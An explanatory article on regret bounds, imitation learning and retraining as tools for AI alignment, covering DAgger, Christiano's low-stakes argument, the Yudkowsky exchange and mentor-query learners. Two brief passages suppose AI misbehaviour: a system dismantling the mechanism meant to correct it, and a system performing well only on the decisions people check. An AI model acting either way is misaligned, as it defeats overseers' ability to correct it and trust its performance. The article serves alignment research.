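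Low regret does not always mean good performance. If the tax law changed after every 100 clients, the learner in the example would always be catching up, and its average loss would be about 0.5. Its regret would still be small, because no fixed answer could do better. The bound is useful only if some single predictor in the family does well over the whole sequence, such as one that also uses the date.

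### Collecting labels where the system actually goes

The same idea can help a system that imitates an expert and drifts into situations missing from the demonstrations. The method that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as a loop:

1. Train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, on the expert's demonstrations.
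2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

Each pass through the loop is one round of online learning. The loss in a round is the policy's error rate in the situations it reached itself. Suppose a single policy could match the expert on 99.9% of all recorded situations, and the average regret is 0.1 percentage points. Then the trained policies err, on average, in at most 0.2% of the situations they reach, so at least one has an error rate of 0.2% or lower.

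For a task of 1,000 steps in which the expert can always recover from a mistake within five steps, the earlier uεT bound allows at most 5 × 0.002 × 1,000 = 10 wrong steps. With demonstrations alone, an error rate of 0.1% in situations the expert encounters allows up to 1,000 wrong steps.

Retraining on all the data is not essential. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that any method whose average regret goes to zero, such as gradient descent, gives the same kind of guarantee. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

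DAgger needs an expert who can label unfamiliar situations and an environment that restarts, because the policy has to make mistakes before the expert can correct them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) compares the restarts to giving a driver a new car after every crash. It also reports that DAgger's guarantee can require on the order of T² expert labels for a task of T steps.

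### When no single decision matters much

Christiano's essay *low stakes alignment* uses regret bounds to argue that retraining can limit the harm from distribution shift in low-stakes settings. A setting is low-stakes if any small set of decisions has little effect, so only average performance over long periods matters. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but people can collect the new cases and retrain it before the losses add up.

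The argument depends on two quantities:

- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, including its later consequences.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.

The goal is to keep the system's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an aligned model (one that acts as people intend), to at most the order of ρk√T. The following figures assume that a decision can cost at most $10, retraining lags 100 decisions behind, and the constant factor is 1.

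| Decisions | Bound on the total shortfall | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 million | $10 million | $0.10 |

The bound in the first row adds no information, because 10,000 decisions that cost at most $10 each can't cost more than $100,000 anyway. The bound helps only when T is larger than k², which means more than a million decisions if the delay is 1,000 decisions. If a single decision could cost $1 billion, the bound after 100 million decisions would still be $10 million per decision.

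A decision's cost also depends on what happens afterwards, so it is not obvious that the costs of separate decisions can simply be added. Christiano handles this by defining Uₜ(y) as the expected total value if the system chooses y at decision t and an aligned model makes all later decisions. If the system chooses yₜ and the aligned model would have chosen y*ₜ, the decision costs

Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)

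The value still achievable after decision t, Uₜ(yₜ), equals the starting value for the next decision, Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁). If we add up the value lost at each decision, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of acting well throughout minus the value actually achieved. A learner with low regret on the individual decisions therefore has a small total shortfall.

### Does the bound hold for neural networks?

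Christiano has no proof of the √T bound for neural networks, where gradient training can miss the best parameters even on a fixed distribution. He gives three reasons for expecting something similar:

- If training can't find the best parameters, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. The relevant comparison is therefore with the best model that training can actually find.
- Any satisfactory method for aligning AI must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. That is roughly what the regret bound needs.
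- The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with such a bound, and he would change his mind if new evidence went against it.

One commenter objected to the first reason. The best model that training can find may be the wrong standard, because people or some other kind of system might do the job better.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves a regret bound for extremely wide ReLU networks whose parameters stay close to their random starting values. Near those values, the loss is almost convex, and the deviation from convexity adds only a small error per round. The regret bound over T rounds therefore has one term that grows like √T and another that grows like T but shrinks as the network gets wider.

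Halving the average regret in this bound takes four times as many rounds and a network 64 times as wide. The theorem also requires a minimum width, which depends on how many separate inputs the network must be able to fit with arbitrary answers. For only ten inputs, the minimum is at least 10³⁶ neurons per layer, ignoring constants. The theorem compares the network with the best one near the same starting point, so it doesn't cover networks that change substantially during training.

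Continued training can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. Suppose a driving system retrains only on recent data, forgets how to handle snow every summer, and makes 500 mistakes each winter while relearning it. After 20 winters it has made 10,000 of these mistakes, and the total grows in proportion to time. If one fixed model could handle both seasons, the system's regret would eventually exceed any bound proportional to √T.

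Shenfeld and colleagues and Ren and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on new data can damage old abilities, but they measured the effect of learning one new task, not the total loss over many rounds of retraining. DAgger limits forgetting by keeping all earlier examples, but its dataset grows with every round.

### Yudkowsky's objection: "weird squiggles"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that gradient descent learns the intended function closely enough. In an online exchange about Christiano's research agenda, he predicted that training would produce a function that mostly matches the intended behaviour but has "weird squiggles", like the errors that adversarial examples expose in image classifiers. He thought more computing power would not remove these squiggles.

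According to Yudkowsky, this matters most for powerful systems. A system that searches hard for good plans will produce plans unlike anything in its training data, so it is likely to run into inputs where the learned function is wrong. Ordinary tests would rarely include those inputs.

Christiano agreed that a model can fail on inputs unlike its training data. He answered that the system should train on exactly the strange inputs it generates, and keep doing so as they change. He thought all the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks achieving a regret bound in practice. His best guess was that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger model and more data, and that with enough of both, training on adversarial examples would probably work.

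The two also disagreed about how much work this would take. Yudkowsky expected long and unpredictable difficulties that a developer in a race would not have time for. Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that alignment methods would keep working as AI grows more capable, without requiring ever more effort. He understood Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they would not.

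Another participant pointed out that a regret bound does not show when the mistakes will occur. If a system's regret is still 1,000 below the bound when people start to rely on it, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Christiano accepted this but replied that a task could be repeated 1,001 times if necessary, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of all the training.

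This reply works for tasks that people can repeat, such as a test of another system. It does not help when the system acts in the world too quickly for people to correct it. Christiano agreed that distribution shift after deployment could require more human feedback, and said this is true of any machine-learning system.

### When one mistake is too many

A system that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions is right 99.9% of the time. But if each mistake has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance of avoiding such harm altogether is only 37%. Christiano called this the harder problem because a system might fail by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it.

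Learning by trial and error can't solve this problem. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that any untried action could turn out very well or disastrously, and a learner can't tell which without trying it. They therefore let the learner ask a mentor what to do, and assume that the mentor's advice for one input is nearly as good for similar inputs.

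Even then, they proved that in the worst case, a learner that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor could certainly avoid one. For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 decisions on average. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the learner work out which is safe in another.

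A learner that receives a million inputs and makes 1,000 queries can cover at most 1,000 of the 10,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and guesses wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 risky decisions. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000.

The learner can do better if the mentor's rule belongs to a known family with a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated. It can then use a standard online method most of the time and ask for help whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not taken on any nearby input. As T grows, both the share of decisions on which it asks for help and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor go to zero.

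The number of input features strongly affects how quickly this happens. The figures below are for a million decisions and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Input features | Share of decisions on which the learner asks | Extra risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to learners that must also earn rewards where actions can have permanent effects. The learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the learner still asks for help less and less often. With ten features, halving the bound on the average shortfall from the mentor's reward takes about four million times as many steps.

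Without a mentor, a learner may still be able to protect itself by declining to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) shows that this can work when some inputs are close enough to known ones for the learner to experiment cautiously. If every input is far from any known one, the learner can't explore safely, and its average regret can't be guaranteed to go to zero.

Christiano proposes training a system to stay well away from anything irreversible, even if it performs its ordinary tasks imperfectly. Another AI system would search for inputs that make the first one fail. This tester needs to perform well only on average, because people can repeat the search. If each search misses an existing failure 10% of the time and the misses are independent, three searches will all miss it only 0.1% of the time.

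A critic replied that avoiding catastrophe is not a separate part of a task such as preventing nuclear war, because all of the system's reasoning bears on it. Dividing such a task into many small decisions helps if the errors are independent, but a flaw in the system could make many of them wrong in the same way. Repeated searches have the same weakness, because a blind spot in the tester would make all three searches fail.

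### When the value of decisions does not add up

Another objection is that a system's usefulness may not be the sum of the value of each decision it makes. One wrong character can crash a program, so a program with 99.9% of its characters right may still be useless. If two copies of a system have to meet somewhere, choosing sensible places doesn't help them unless they choose the same one.

Christiano replied that each decision should be judged by the difference it makes, given how the system will probably act in its other decisions. He conceded that this can leave training stuck. If a prize requires three right answers and the system currently gets none right, correcting one answer makes no difference. He would let the person or system giving feedback correct for this, for instance by penalising the first mistake. He added that rival systems trained on feedback would have the same problem.

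His definition of Uₜ already treats the program this way. It assumes that all later decisions are good, so the first wrong character loses the full value of the program and any further errors lose nothing more. The losses then add up correctly, but ρ is the value of a whole program, not of a single character. For programs of 1,000 characters and k = 1, the ρk√T bound is informative only after more than 1,000 programs.

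### Who supplies the correct answers?

Retraining helps only if someone can label the new cases correctly. If the tax adviser's software were retrained on answers based on the old law, it would keep giving those answers, however often it was retrained. As in ordinary supervised learning, the model would learn the systematic errors in its labels.

Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute the true value of each decision, since the consequences may take years to appear. He therefore only asks that decisions be as good as the aligned model's according to reasonable expectations at the time. He also notes that thousands of small changes that people don't understand can add up to serious harm, even when each decision is low-stakes. He makes the low-stakes assumption to set aside distribution shift, so that researchers can concentrate on finding a good training objective.

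One commenter observed that continued training does not remove the problem of generalisation. The model no longer has to generalise far to new situations, but the feedback has to be right in every one of them.

People do not have to check every decision. Christiano notes that evaluating a random 1% of them still gives a regret bound, but one up to 100 times larger. The sample has to be random, because a system could otherwise do well on the decisions people check and badly on the rest.

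### An imitator that asks when plausible models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that learns throughout its use, never needs a restart, and asks a human demonstrator for help before it makes a mistake instead of afterwards. It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it raises the weights of the models that predicted the action well. At each step, it then does the following:

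1. It selects the most plausible models. A setting α determines how many: the smaller α is, the more models it takes seriously.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the selected models gives to it.
3. It chooses an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it lets the demonstrator choose.

For example, suppose one model of a driver brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1, while another brakes with probability 0.6 and swerves with probability 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1, and asks the driver with probability 0.3.

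As long as the true model is among those selected, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If w is the true model's prior weight, this condition holds at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the probability of asking goes to zero over time. If θₜ is that probability at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps is at most

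|A| (24/w + 12) / α³

The imitator was tested in a simulated travel agency, where it sent restaurant recommendations to three demanding clients. A client would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The list contained about half a million models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client left.

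The proven limit is far weaker than this result. With equal prior weights, the formula gives a limit of about 10⁵⁰, which would allow the imitator to ask the demonstrator at every step for longer than any system will run. A related theorem shows that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, but with these settings it is useful only for events with an extraordinarily small probability.

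The guarantee also requires the true model of the demonstrator to be on the list. If it is missing, all the plausible models may agree on a wrong action, and the imitator will then take it without asking. Cohen and colleagues admit that this requirement is often unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They also have no general method for estimating w, which an engineer needs to choose α.
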